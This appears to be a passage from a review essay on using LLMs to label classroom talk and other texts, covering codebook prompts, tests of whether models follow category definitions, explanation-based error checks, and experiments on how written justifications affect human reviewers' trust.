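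The explanation fully covers the second step but none of the first. If the LLM answers yes to "Is the teacher asking for the thinking behind it?", the teacher still doesn't know why it did. The bottleneck also doesn't explain an earlier classifier that worked from one direct prompt. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same distinction for classifiers built from sparse features, noting that a readable system made for a task may not explain the language model it came from. This matters little if a school uses the bottleneck for its labels, but a great deal if the school keeps the old classifier and shows teachers the bottleneck's reasons.

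### Rules that run without the LLM

An LLM can also help train a rule-based classifier that then runs without it. *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (Gao, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) does this with a Tsetlin machine, which learns rules about which words are present or absent. A rule such as "parliament AND election" votes for or against a category when a text contains both words. The label is the category with the highest total of votes for minus votes against.

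The training has three stages. GPT-4o receives a dataset's name, subject and category names, and breaks each category into "sub-intents", or reasons a text might belong to it. For positive film reviews, these include "positive due to plot" and "positive due to acting". GPT-4o then writes 200 short texts for each sub-intent, starting with simple examples and adding variety.

Next, a first Tsetlin machine learns from these invented texts, using only rules about words that are present. The researchers extract the words it relies on most, such as "story", "engaging" and "twist" for "positive due to plot". The first machine then matches each real text to a sub-intent and adds the related words to the text. A second machine learns from the expanded texts and their correct labels. New texts go through the same steps without the LLM.

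| Dataset | Tsetlin machine alone | With LLM help | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 topics | 88.3 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| Reuters news, 8 topics | 96.2 | 97.9 | 97.5 |
| Reuters news, 52 topics | 84.6 | 94.5 | 94.3 |
| Full film reviews | 90.6 | 92.1 | 93.5 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 75.6 | 85.2 | 94.0 |
| Cancer research abstracts | 77.4 | 81.9 | 82.9 |

The figures are accuracy percentages, except for the last row, which is an F1 score. BERT is an older language model that researchers train for each task. The rules matched BERT or came within two points of it when classifying topics. They were almost nine points behind on single sentences from reviews, where tone and word order matter more. Gao and colleagues took the comparison scores from earlier papers and did not compare the rules with an LLM classifier, so we don't know how much accuracy would be lost by replacing one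 with rules.

The rules explain the Tsetlin machine's labels, not GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o labelled none of the real texts and the second machine learned from the datasets' own labels. The method therefore avoids the need to explain an LLM.

A readable rule can still be a bad reason for a label. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the sentence is "There was no evidence of immunosuppression." The first machine adds "immune", "suppression" and three other words. This satisfies a rule requiring "immune" and "suppression", so the sentence is labeled as being about evading the immune system. Gao and colleagues count this as a corrected error because the new label matches the dataset's. But the rule ignores "no evidence of", so a sentence with the opposite meaning would also satisfy it. The explanation also includes "suppression", which isn't a separate word in the original sentence. In another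 example, the added words include "engaging" and "plot", neither of which the reviewer wrote. Users need to see which words were added, because otherwise the explanation will seem to quote words that aren't in the text.

### Someone still has to choose the concepts

Each of these methods needs a source for the meaning of its categories or parts. In the Bloom study, that meaning came from the people who had labelled the questions, and the probe learned to reproduce their judgements. A probe trained on an LLM's own undefined labels would instead learn whatever pattern those labels followed, and the researcher would still have to work out what that pattern was.

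Prototypes have the same problem, even though the method finds them by grouping similar sentences, because the groups don't come with names. ProtoSurE's "Cleanliness" prototype matches a sentence about a spotless room and a comfortable bed, which would fit the names "Comfort" or "Room quality" equally well. Wei and colleagues describe how the method finds the nearest sentence, but not how anyone chooses a name from it.

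The choice matters more when people disagree about a construct's boundaries. Suppose the nearest sentence to a classroom prototype is "How did you know it was a right angle?" One person might name the prototype "asks for justification", another "asks how the student did something", and a third "talks about geometry". The surrogate's arithmetic doesn't show which name is right. A reader given the second name would expect "How did you solve it?" to match, although the TalkMoves codebook classes that question as pressing for accuracy.

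With the Tsetlin machine, an LLM (GPT-4o) makes the choice. It invents the sub-intents largely from the category names, so it draws on the same everyday associations that would have decided the labels in a prompt with no definitions. Given "pressing for reasoning", it might well propose "asks how the student solved the problem" as a sub-intent. Training on expert labels could correct some of the consequences, but only with enough examples of such questions.

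The missing definition is at least easier to notice in these readable substitutes than in a bare label, because a teacher can read the list of sub-intents, prototypes or bottleneck questions and object to an entry before the classifier labels any lessons. But to decide whether "How did you solve it?" belongs on the list, the teacher needs an explanation of what pressing for reasoning means and why it differs from pressing for accuracy.

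## What changes when the theory is written into the prompt

Researchers can write their theory into the prompt, and many social scientists already have it in the codebooks they write for human coders. Adding a codebook can make labels much more accurate when the categories are technical, but it may do little when they have familiar names. Accurate labels don't show that the model is applying the codebook's definitions, because it can also reach the right label through the category's name or through examples.

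### Taking a codebook apart

*Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) measures how much each part of a codebook contributes. It uses three codebooks from experimental economics, where researchers study decisions by having people play games with known payoffs. One sorts players' chat messages into promises and empty talk. The messages come from a public goods game, in which players choose how much to pay into a shared pot. The other two rate the strategic thinking in a message, one for a voting game and one for a set of coordination games.

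These ratings are based on a theory called level-k reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't think about what others will do. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level-1 players, and so on. A person has to know the theory to understand what "level 2" means, whereas most people already know what a promise is.

Çelebi and Penczynski divided their codebooks into classification instructions, which define the categories and settle edge cases; context, which describes the game; theory, which explains level-k reasoning; and worked examples. The promise codebook has no theory part. They varied the parts independently and tested GPT 5.4, the smaller GPT 5.4-nano, and a large and a small version of the open model Qwen 3.5. In the shortest prompt for the voting game, the model has to rate a player's strategic thinking as 0, 1, 2 or 3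 without being told what the numbers mean.

The table shows GPT 5.4's accuracy in percent. Some figures are calculated from the differences that Çelebi and Penczynski report. "Full text" means the instructions, context and any theory, without examples.

| Prompt | Promises | Strategic thinking, voting game | Strategic thinking, coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 73.2 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
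| One line, with reasoning | 82.7 | 35.9 | 69.3 |
| One line and examples | 89.8 | 84.8 | 70.0 |
| Full text | 74.2 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Full text, with reasoning | 73.0 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| Full text and examples | 88.2 | 84.0 | 81.7 |

The full text raised accuracy by more than 30 points on both strategic-thinking tasks. On promises it added one point, which is not statistically significant. Çelebi and Penczynski say this is because the model had already learned what a promise is, but needed instructions in the prompt to recognize levels of reasoning. *Improving Alignment Between Human and Machine Codes* (2025) raises the same concern about psychology, where constructs have precise theoretical definitions that a model's training data may represent poorly.

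The label "pressing for reasoning" falls somewhere between "promise" and "level of reasoning", because its words are familiar but the TalkMoves convention for labelling "How did you solve it?" is not. The promise results suggest that examples may convey such conventions better than definitions. GPT 5.4 mislabelled about a quarter of the messages with or without the full text, but only 10% to 12% once the prompt included the codebook's 21 examples.

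Çelebi and Penczynski's main result is that GPT 5.4 reaches 82% to 88% agreement with human annotators when codebooks are used as prompts, though they sometimes attribute this range to all four models. With the same prompts, GPT 5.4-nano scored 71% to 78%, the small Qwen model 68% to 83%, and the large one 78% to 87%. The full text without examples even lowered the large Qwen model's accuracy on promises from 70.5% to 66.2%.

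The scores also leave out the hardest cases, because Çelebi and Penczynski tested only messages that both human annotators had labelled the same way. For promises, the annotators' initial agreement was 0.48, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A written definition matters most for the messages they disagreed about. Classroom talk is also much more varied than the messages in experimental economics, which Çelebi and Penczynski acknowledge is a favourable setting because the rules of a game limit what players talk about.

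### Accurate labels without a stated criterion

Adding the theory as separate text helped a good deal when the instructions were only one line long. Once the prompt contained the detailed instructions, adding theory and context made little difference to GPT 5.4 or the large Qwen model. Those instructions have 6 to 15 points per category, covering what to include and how to settle edge cases, so they already spell out what the theory implies for each label. A new human coder could also follow them without knowing the reasons behind them.

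A theory included in the prompt may not affect the labels, which complicates explanations that appeal to it. Suppose a prompt includes both the TalkMoves rules and the idea that pressing for reasoning holds students accountable to rigorous thinking. If the model gives the same labels without that idea, an explanation that mentions rigorous thinking may still be a good justification, but the model didn't need the idea to produce the labels. The theory could still matter for questions that no rule covers, but an overall accuracy score doesn't separate those questions from the rest.

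On the voting game, a one-line prompt with 13 examples did about as well as the full text. On promises, examples did much better than the full text, but on the coordination games, where the codebook supplied only five, they did worse. A model can therefore rate strategic thinking accurately without being told what the levels mean. It follows some criterion that fits the examples, but the prompt doesn't state that criterion, so the model's explanation can't be compared with it.

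In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) show that examples alone can work about as well as examples with a codebook. They added to each prompt the labelled training texts most similar to the one being classified. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 0.55 with the codebook alone, 0.77 with the codebook and similar examples, and 0.78 with the examples alone. They then left out the LLM and gave each text the most common label among the training texts most similar to it, a method that uses no definitions. On the two tasks where examples had helped the LLM most, this recovered 74% to 93% of the improvement.

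Çelebi and Penczynski measured only accuracy, not explanations. Their results are a good reason to write a detailed codebook and include its examples, but they don't show that a model with a codebook gives truer reasons for its labels.

### Whether reasoning can replace a definition

Reasoning before answering might help a model infer what an undefined category means, but its effect with the one-line prompt varied by task. It raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by 9.5 points on promises and 19.7 points on the coordination games, but lowered it by 11.5 points on the voting game, to 35.9%. Random guessing among the voting game's four levels would give 25%.

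With the full text in the prompt, reasoning made no significant difference to GPT 5.4's scores on any task, but it raised the smaller models' scores on the promise task by 6.5 to 9.4 points. On that task, GPT 5.4 scored 9.7 points lower when it reasoned with the full text than when it reasoned with one line.

On the strategic-thinking tasks, however, the definitions helped far more than the reasoning did. If a model starts from a wrong guess about a meaning, careful reasoning will lead to the wrong label.

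### Testing whether the model uses the definition

In ordinary use, a category's name, definition and examples all point to the same label. Before their study of protest definitions, Halterman and Keith proposed tests in *Codebook LLMs* (2025) that separate these influences by changing the codebook while keeping the text the same.

A teacher asks "Why did you write seven?" to learn the thinking that led to 7. The table shows what a model should answer if it follows the TalkMoves definitions, and what it would answer if it used only the label names.

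| Change to the codebook | Label if the model follows the definitions | Label if it follows the names |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pressing for reasoning | Pressing for reasoning |
| Reverse the order of the entries | Pressing for reasoning | Pressing for reasoning |
| Rename the categories "Label 1" (explain thinking) and "Label 2" (make a contribution) | Label 1 | No basis for choosing |
| Swap the two names, so that "pressing for accuracy" now means prompting students to explain their thinking | Pressing for accuracy | Pressing for reasoning |

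Only the swap makes the two kinds of model give different answers that a researcher can predict. Reordering instead tests whether the model reads the whole codebook consistently.

Another of Halterman and Keith's tests adds an arbitrary exclusion to the codebook, for example that a category doesn't apply if the document mentions elephants. They run the model with and without this rule, on versions of the text with and without a mention of elephants. A model that follows the codebook should reject the category only when both the rule and the mention are present.

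Halterman and Keith applied these tests to two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using a codebook for political violence in Pakistan. Both models did poorly on the elephant test, and both did worse with neutral or swapped names than with the original codebook. Mistral-7B scored 0.53 with the complete codebook, 0.20 with only names and short definitions, and 0.29 with only names. The definitions helped, if at all, only when the clarifications and examples were also included.

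They also read samples of Mistral-7B's output. The model labelled a sentence supporting more spending on education as support for welfare, although the codebook explicitly excludes education from that category. It labelled an event a "rally", a word that appeared in the article's first sentence, although the event fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration. Both are the kind of error that the keyword rule would produce.

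#### A better codebook, but not a closer reading

In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, Zixian He, Bharath Raahul Murugesan, Patrick Brandt and Yibo Hu ran similar tests on a task that depends heavily on definitions. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had to label what one political actor does to another, using 15 categories. If an activist announces a hunger strike against the security forces, the label is "threaten". Carrying out the strike is "protest", and ending it after negotiations is "yield". Reports of all three actions contain the words "hunger strike", so those words can't determine the label.

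The average score rose from 0.457 with only the category names to 0.574 with short definitions, and to 0.633 when the codebook also included examples and rules for confusing cases. When the models only had to tell cooperation from conflict, the score rose only from 0.893 to 0.914. As with promises, the written guidance helped little when the everyday meaning of the category names was enough.

Reversing the order of the entries in the detailed codebook changed 21.2% of the labels in a sample of 312 texts, while accuracy stayed at about 62%. With neutral label names, the score was 0.519, so the models could still use the definitions to a good extent when the names didn't help. With swapped names, it was 0.081, about what random guessing among 15 labels would achieve. The short codebook scored slightly higher than the detailed one on both name tests, so the additions that made the labels more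 accurate did not make the models follow the definitions more closely.

The swap result probably exaggerates the failure. The researchers changed the name on each entry but left the original names in the general instructions and in some definitions. For example, one instruction still said that a protest making a request counts as "protest", so a model that obeyed it would fail the test. The researchers acknowledge that the result can't separate the effect of familiar names from the effect of these conflicting instructions.

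Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects here too. It lowered the average score on the full test from 0.633 to 0.477, but in the smaller sample it raised accuracy slightly and the swap score from 0.081 to 0.152, which is still very low.

An earlier system scored 0.824, well above any of the LLMs. It turns the codebook into statements about the two actors and uses a language model only to rate how well the text supports each one. A hand-written decision tree then determines the label, including whether the action has happened or is still to come. As in a concept bottleneck, the written rules are guaranteed to govern the final step.

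#### Neither following the definitions nor ignoring them

Mishra and colleagues removed one weakness of the swap test by using ten rearrangements of each codebook. They checked whether Mistral-7B chose the label that now had the right definition, kept the original label, or did neither.

| Texts | Number of labels | Followed the moved definition | Kept the original label | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
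| Reports of US protests | 8 | 10.8% | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| Reports of violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.9% | 20.9% | 66.2% |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 49 | 3.2% | 30.3% | 66.5% |

The model rarely followed the moved definitions, and on the protest reports it did so less often than random guessing among eight labels would. But the moved definitions still disrupted its choices. With the normal codebook, it scored about 0.55 on the reports from Pakistan, yet after the rearrangement it kept the original label only 21% of the time.

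Training on expert labels made the models more likely to apply the labels' original meanings. After Mishra and colleagues trained two models on each dataset, agreement with the original labels under the rearranged codebooks rose in all six cases, by 5 to 29 points. Agreement with the moved definitions rose reliably in only one case, by 2 points. If a school trained a classifier on its old labels and then revised its definition of pressing for reasoning, the classifier could therefore keep applying the old definition.

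The models followed the new scheme much more often when the examples in the prompt also used the rearranged labels. Anyone who revises a definition should therefore replace the old examples too, because the model may follow those examples instead of the new definition.

#### How much a failed test proves

Results for other models are more mixed. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, swapped the definitions given to GPT-4 and three smaller models. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, GPT-4's score fell only from 0.83 to 0.74 on a general task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. On posts about mental health, it fell from 0.35 to 0.17. The paper concludes that models use definitions inconsistently and depend on them more in specialized fields. When the researchers gave GPT-4 plainly wrong definitions for the general task,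 it declined to answer because the definitions conflicted, which made the problem visible.

That refusal points to a problem with the swap test. A human coder who read that "pressing for accuracy" means asking students to explain their thinking might suspect a misprint and use the ordinary meaning. None of these studies reports how people do on the same test. A model could also ignore an absurd definition but follow a sensible one that changes which borderline cases belong to a familiar category. Failing the test therefore shows that the label names strongly influence the model, but not that the definitions in the normal codebook have no effect.

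Passing the swap would also leave a gap. A model might look for the word "why" and choose whichever entry mentions explaining. It would pass because it reads the definitions, but it would still mislabel "Why is the door open?"

A gentler test would change only one boundary. A researcher could move "How did you solve it?" from pressing for accuracy to pressing for reasoning, then check that the labels for such questions change while the labels for "What is 6 times 6?" stay the same. Asirvatham and colleagues ran a test of this kind with wildlife posts, and GPT followed a definition that restricted "pro environment" to clean energy. Most of the failures come from models with fewer than 10 billion weights, so the leading models of late 2026 may not fail in the same way.

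### Results from education

Bloom's taxonomy is famous enough for the model to know it already. *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification* (Faraji, Molavi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 4,179 questions from five collections. Given only a question and a request for its Bloom level, GPT-5 scored between 0.71 and 0.76. A trained BERT model scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on the collection it had learned from, but its score fell by 0.28 on average when it was tested on another. Faraji and colleagues attribute the drop to teachers labelling the same question differently depending on their aims and courses.

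The best prompt added lists of typical verbs for each level and examples that experienced teachers had chosen from each collection. With this prompt, GPT-5 scored between 0.76 and 0.84. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the examples came from the same collections as the test questions, and Faraji and colleagues don't describe removing them from the test. In the smallest collection, up to 60 of the 126 questions could have been examples.

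None of their prompts defined the levels. The verb lists raised scores by up to 5 points over the examples alone, and they amount to a written keyword rule. If the model explains that a question belongs to "create" because it contains "design", the explanation may be faithful and match the prompt exactly, but a teacher could still object that a student who has memorized a design isn't creating anything.

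Less familiar theories are harder for LLMs to apply. *When LLMs Fall Short in Deductive Coding* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of medical students interviewing a patient played by ChatGPT. Two medical experts had labelled what the students said with a 12-category codebook. The researchers trained BERT models on these labels and gave LLMs the codebook without training them. The table shows agreement with the experts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

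| Category | Example | Trained BERT | GPT-4o with the codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine background question | "Do you have any other discomfort?" | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Specifying a symptom | "What triggered your chest pain today?" | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Reasoning about the cause of disease | "Does the pain get worse when climbing stairs?" | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Repeating an earlier question | "Do you have shortness of breath?" | 0.00 | 0.13 |

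The question about stairs is much like "Why did you write seven?" It asks about a symptom, but the codebook classifies it by the reasoning behind it, since a student might ask it to test a possible diagnosis. GPT-4o and its smaller version often assigned such questions to broader categories, such as routine questions or questions about symptoms. Narrowing the task to one yes-or-no decision per category made the results worse.

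Li and colleagues conclude that LLMs are poorly suited to this kind of coding and rely on their own reading of the category names. The comparison supports a weaker claim, because BERT learned from thousands of expert labels and the LLMs from none, GPT-4o is now an old model, and Li and colleagues didn't rename or swap any categories to test whether the names were responsible. The categories also overlap so much that it's often impossible to tell from a question's wording which one applies. BERT did better on the frequent categories without being given the codebook, which is another case of accurate labels with no stated criterion.

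### A standard to check the label against

People can check a label against a definition in the prompt even if they know nothing about how the model works. Suppose a classifier labels "How did you solve it?" as pressing for reasoning and explains that the teacher wants the student's thinking. If the prompt contained only the category names, a teacher who disagreed could not show that the label is wrong, because it is correct under Grand Valley's guide and wrong under the TalkMoves codebook. If the prompt contained the TalkMoves codebook, the teacher could show that the label is wrong by citing the codebook's convention.

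This check doesn't require a faithful explanation. Two teachers who have never met can apply the same rule to the same question and should usually agree. If they don't, the rule needs rewriting. The standard is only as good as the codebook. In Halterman and Keith's simulation, an incomplete codebook produced biased results even when the coder made no errors.

A definition also makes it easier to write a convincing justification, because the model can reuse the definition's wording. The 2024 preprint of *Codebook LLMs*, by Halterman and Keith, gives an example in which Mistral-7B classified a news report about schoolboys demonstrating for the release of a detained student. The schoolboys clashed with the Rangers, a state security force, which led to scuffles and firing. The model labelled this a violent political demonstration and explained that it fitted the definition, repeating the codebook's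 phrase about crowds mobilizing in response to a political event.

The label is reasonable and the explanation cites the right definition, but the model could have chosen the label from its name and then copied the definition to justify it. "Violent political demonstration" is a fair description of the event in ordinary English, and the same model did poorly when Halterman and Keith added an exclusion or swapped the label names in the same codebook.

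He and colleagues suggest that future systems should return the codebook rule they are applying along with each label. This would make the explanation easier to test. A teacher could read the rule and decide whether it supports the label. Separately, a researcher could delete or reverse the rule, run the classifier again, and see whether the label changes. If it doesn't, the rule may still justify the label but probably didn't cause it.

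### When theories conflict or fit the data badly

A critic might reply that somebody still has to choose the codebook's theory, and the theories disagree. *How Do I ...?* (Neagu, Messer and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this. In the study, 11 LLMs sorted questions that students had asked chatbots, using four published schemes with their definitions, examples or keywords. Three people sorted a sample of the same questions.

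One engineering student asked, roughly, why they couldn't apply the drag force to the shear stress and then substitute the result. The question's label depended on the scheme and, for some schemes, also on who applied it.

| Where the scheme came from | Labels from the 11 LLMs | Labels from the 3 people |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutoring | Expectational (5), cause (4), two others (1 each) | Expectational (2), cause (1) |
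| Algebra tutoring software | About principles (8), about process (3) | About principles (2), about process (1) |
| A medical course with study before class | Reason why (11) | Reason why (3) |
| Open-ended questions online | Procedural (6), cause (5) | Procedural, concept, judgmental (1 each) |

An explanation can be sound under one scheme and irrelevant under another. "The student wants to know why a method fails" is a good reason for the label "reason why", but it doesn't support "procedural", the label that most of the LLMs chose under the fourth scheme. Schemes can reasonably disagree because each serves its own purpose, as the four definitions of protest do. But because they can disagree, a grounded explanation justifies a label only to someone who accepts the scheme it relies on for the task.

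The LLMs agreed with one another slightly more than the people did, at 0.53 compared with 0.47. Neagu and colleagues rightly don't treat this as evidence that the LLMs were more accurate. Many messages contained several requests, but the prompts allowed only one label per message, so some of the disagreement among people probably came from the schemes.

A theory can also fit new data badly. The tutoring scheme labels procedural questions "deep" because a student who asks a human tutor how to do something is usually thinking about the method. Students often ask a chatbot how to do something just to get the next step or to have it do the work. Some requests, such as "can u do it", show no sign of deep thought, while a request for a summary or flash cards may well help a student learn. A classifier could apply the scheme perfectly and still mislead a teacher about how much the students were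 thinking.

The algebra scheme has an "interface" category for questions about the learning software, such as whether a student can change an answer after entering it. In the programming course, one student asked, "Can you show me the backend API for this wrapper", which is about a programming interface. All 11 models labelled it "interface", but Neagu and colleagues could tell that the label didn't fit because the scheme's creators had written down what they meant by the word.

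## What teachers, researchers and error checks can do with a justification

Anyone who knows a scheme can recognize a wrong label such as "interface", but a classifier may label thousands of remarks, and nobody will read them all. A program could use the classifier's written justifications to pick out labels that are probably wrong. A justification could also persuade a reader to accept a label, or help a teacher or student contest a decision.

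A justification that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another. To help detect errors, justifications only have to be worded differently for right and wrong labels. To persuade someone, a justification only has to be plausible. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs statements they can check, including a true account of what would have changed the label.

### Finding wrong labels from the wording

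*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* tests the first use on classroom talk. GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet labelled utterances from mathematics lessons with the six TalkMoves categories, using the codebook's definitions but no examples. Whenever a model assigned a talk move, the prompt asked it for a concise explanation. This produced 30,300 labels with explanations, which the researchers compared with expert labels. (The abstract calls these 30,300 utterances, but several models labelled the same ones.)

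The researchers then trained a second classifier to predict whether the label was correct, using only the words of the explanation and not the utterance. It gave more weight to words that were frequent in an explanation and rare elsewhere. The best version was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees. On 6,110 explanations from lessons outside its training data, it was correct 81.1% of the time, with a precision of 0.807, a recall of 0.854 and an F1 score of 0.83.

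The paper never states which class the first three scores describe. The abstract gives the recall of 0.854 as evidence that the check found most of the wrong labels. The results section values the high recall because it keeps the check from discarding valid labels, which makes sense only if the recall is for correct labels. The researchers also coded correct labels as 1, the usual code for the class that such scores describe. On that reading, the reported figures imply these results for every 1,000 labels:

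| | Check accepts | Check flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 461 | 79 | 540 |
| Wrong label | 110 | 350 | 460 |

The check would then catch 76% of the wrong labels rather than 85%. That is still useful, because 81% of the labels it accepted would be correct, compared with 54% of all the labels. But the F1 score overstates how well the check works, since accepting every label would already score 0.70. The check also can't find talk moves that the models missed, because the models wrote no explanation when they assigned no label.

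#### Why an unfaithful explanation can still reveal an error

Suppose a classifier follows the keyword rule for "why" questions. For "Why did you write seven?", it can write that the teacher asks the student to justify an answer. For "Why is the door open?", there is no answer to justify, so it may write something vaguer, such as that the teacher invites students to share their thoughts. Neither justification mentions the rule, but the vague wording accompanies the wrong label, so a program can learn to treat vague wording as a sign that a label may be wrong.

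In the study's explanations of labels for "pressing for reasoning", "justify", "because" and "explain why" were signs of a correct label, while "share", "thinking" and "thoughts" were signs of a wrong one. The researchers don't assume that the explanations are faithful. An explanation can expose an error without showing how the model decided, as with the random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined.

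The check may also have learned more about the utterances than about the models. An explanation usually paraphrases the utterance, and the check was trained on thousands of expert judgements. A classifier trained on the utterances themselves might have found the same errors, but the study didn't test one.

The researchers put more emphasis on signs of uncertainty. Explanations of wrong labels contained more words such as "might" and "think", and for most categories they were longer. Such signs can be hard to interpret, as one of the paper's examples shows. Explaining a wrong label, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that the teacher was clarifying the idea that a measurement "might not be the whole volume" because the object was floating. The researchers treat "might" as a sign that the model was uncertain about the label, but here the word is part of the mathematical idea the teacher was clarifying.

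Some of the differences are far too small for a person to use. Causal words such as "because" and "therefore" made up 0.18% of the words in explanations of correct labels and 0.12% in explanations of wrong ones. If each explanation is 20 words long, one such word appears in about every 28 explanations of correct labels and every 42 of wrong ones.

#### Where the check is weakest

The researchers also trained a separate check for each talk move. The F1 score was 0.86 for pressing for accuracy and 0.78 for restating, but 0.48 for pressing for reasoning and 0.46 for getting students to relate to another's ideas, where the general check had scored 0.15. Restating can be identified from the teacher's words, but pressing for reasoning depends on the teacher's purpose, so the checks are least reliable for the labels that teachers are most likely to dispute.

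Part of this gap may arise because F1 tends to be lower when correct labels are rare. If only 20% of the pressing-for-reasoning labels were correct, as with Claude 4.5 Opus in Vanacore and Kizilcec's test, a check that accepted them all would score 0.33, so 0.48 would be a real improvement. The study doesn't report the share of correct labels in each category.

Errors by Claude 4.5 Sonnet were harder to spot, with an F1 score of 0.75, compared with above 0.85 for o3 and GPT-5. The researchers suggest that as models write more fluently, their explanations of wrong labels come to resemble those of right ones. Four models from 2025 can't establish such a trend, and the share of correct labels may have differed between them. Still, anyone who changes the model should test the check again. Telling a model never to hedge would also remove part of the signal the check uses, without correcting any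 labels.

The researchers propose accepting the labels that pass and sending the rest for human review or further analysis. At the rates in the table, people would review 429 of every 1,000 labels, and 110 wrong labels would be accepted without review.

### What an explanation does to its reader

People who review flagged labels will often also see the model's justification, which may influence them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Knows Best?* on a task close to labelling classroom talk. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel to judge whether a tutor's praise was effective, meaning sincere, specific and directed at effort rather than ability. All participants first studied guidelines with examples. GPT-4 supplied labels and, in some conditions, a written reason, highlighting in the text, or both. Each participant judged 20 responses per condition,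 four of which GPT-4 had labelled wrongly.

The table shows how often participants made the wrong judgement about the responses that GPT-4 had mislabelled.

| What participants saw | Tutors | Online panel |
|---|---|---|
| No AI label | 52% | 54% |
| Label only | 66% | 76% |
| Label and highlighting | 65% | 79% |
| Label and written reason | 75% | 80% |
| Label, highlighting and written reason | 72% | 84% |

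People misjudged about half of these responses with no AI involved, so the responses were evidently hard. People made more errors when shown a wrong label, and still more when the label came with a written reason. The effect of written reasons was statistically significant (partial eta squared = 0.086), accounting for about 9% of the variation in this error rate left after setting aside the other effects in the analysis. Highlighting had no significant effect.

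Written reasons also made people less likely to reject correct labels, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Among tutors, adding a reason to the label cut errors on correctly labelled responses from 20.6% to 15.6% but raised errors on mislabelled ones from 66% to 75%. If the same changes applied elsewhere, written reasons would improve accuracy only for classifiers that are right more than 64% of the time. GPT-4 was right 80% of the time here, so the gain in accuracy is about 2 points. With labels that are right 20% of the time, as in the Claude 4.5 Opus example, the reasons would lower accuracy by about 6 points.

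The tutors relied on GPT-4 less than the online panel did. They avoided some of its mistakes but rejected even more of its correct labels, so they averaged 71% correct and the panel 75%. Neither group matched the 80% that GPT-4's labels would have scored alone. Reading the written reasons raised the tutors' average time per response from about 6 seconds to 10. The error rates are rough because each person saw only four wrong labels in each condition. GPT-4 was also right on all of the first five tasks, which may have encouraged people to trust it.

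#### Agreement, confidence and length

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in a preregistered experiment with 308 adults. Each answered eight factual questions that most people get wrong, with help from a fictitious assistant that was right half the time. When the assistant gave a wrong answer without sources, people agreed with it 78.2% of the time if it gave no explanation and 82.8% if it gave one. With an explanation, their average confidence also rose from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. Explanations increased agreement with correct answers too, from 67.2% to 78.2%.

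Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. Explanations of correct answers averaged 5.52 out of 7 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51, so the ratings did not indicate whether an answer was right. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the answer was wrong, they wanted to ask one in 28% of cases, down from 65% without an explanation.

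Links to sources and contradictions in the explanation both reduced people's agreement with wrong answers. When there was no explanation, adding links lowered agreement from 78.2% to 68.2%, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When there was an explanation, people agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers if it was consistent and 69.7% if it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. For a text classifier, the closest equivalents to a source are the codebook entry and the surrounding lines of the transcript, so a display could link to both.

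Length can make an explanation more convincing without making it more informative. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the chance that an LLM's answer was right. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had a median of 24 to 34. People were more confident after reading the long explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence that gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

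In most TalkMoves categories, explanations were longer when the label was wrong, so a teacher who takes length as a sign of care will tend to trust the wrong labels. None of these experiments varied fluency while keeping the content the same, so they don't show how much of the effect comes from fluency.

Readers responded to plain statements of doubt such as "I am not sure". With ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.6 at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' own probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78. The gap narrowed when Steyvers and colleagues analysed only cases where the stated level of doubt matched the model's probability. The models are old, but it is easy to match the stated doubt to the probability for any classifier whose probabilities are available. A teacher should know whether the model gave "pressing for reasoning" a probability of 0.36 or 0.96,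 because the justification may read equally well either way.

#### Giving reasons on both sides

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried giving readers arguments against an LLM's answer as well as for it. They showed 125 people, in five groups of 25, DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong.

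| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The abstract concludes that reasoning and one-sided arguments both make people accept answers whether or not they are right. The table supports this only for one-sided arguments, since people shown the full reasoning accepted wrong answers no more often than before. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, and the paper's main text reports no significance tests, so even the 7-point improvement from two-sided arguments may be due to chance.

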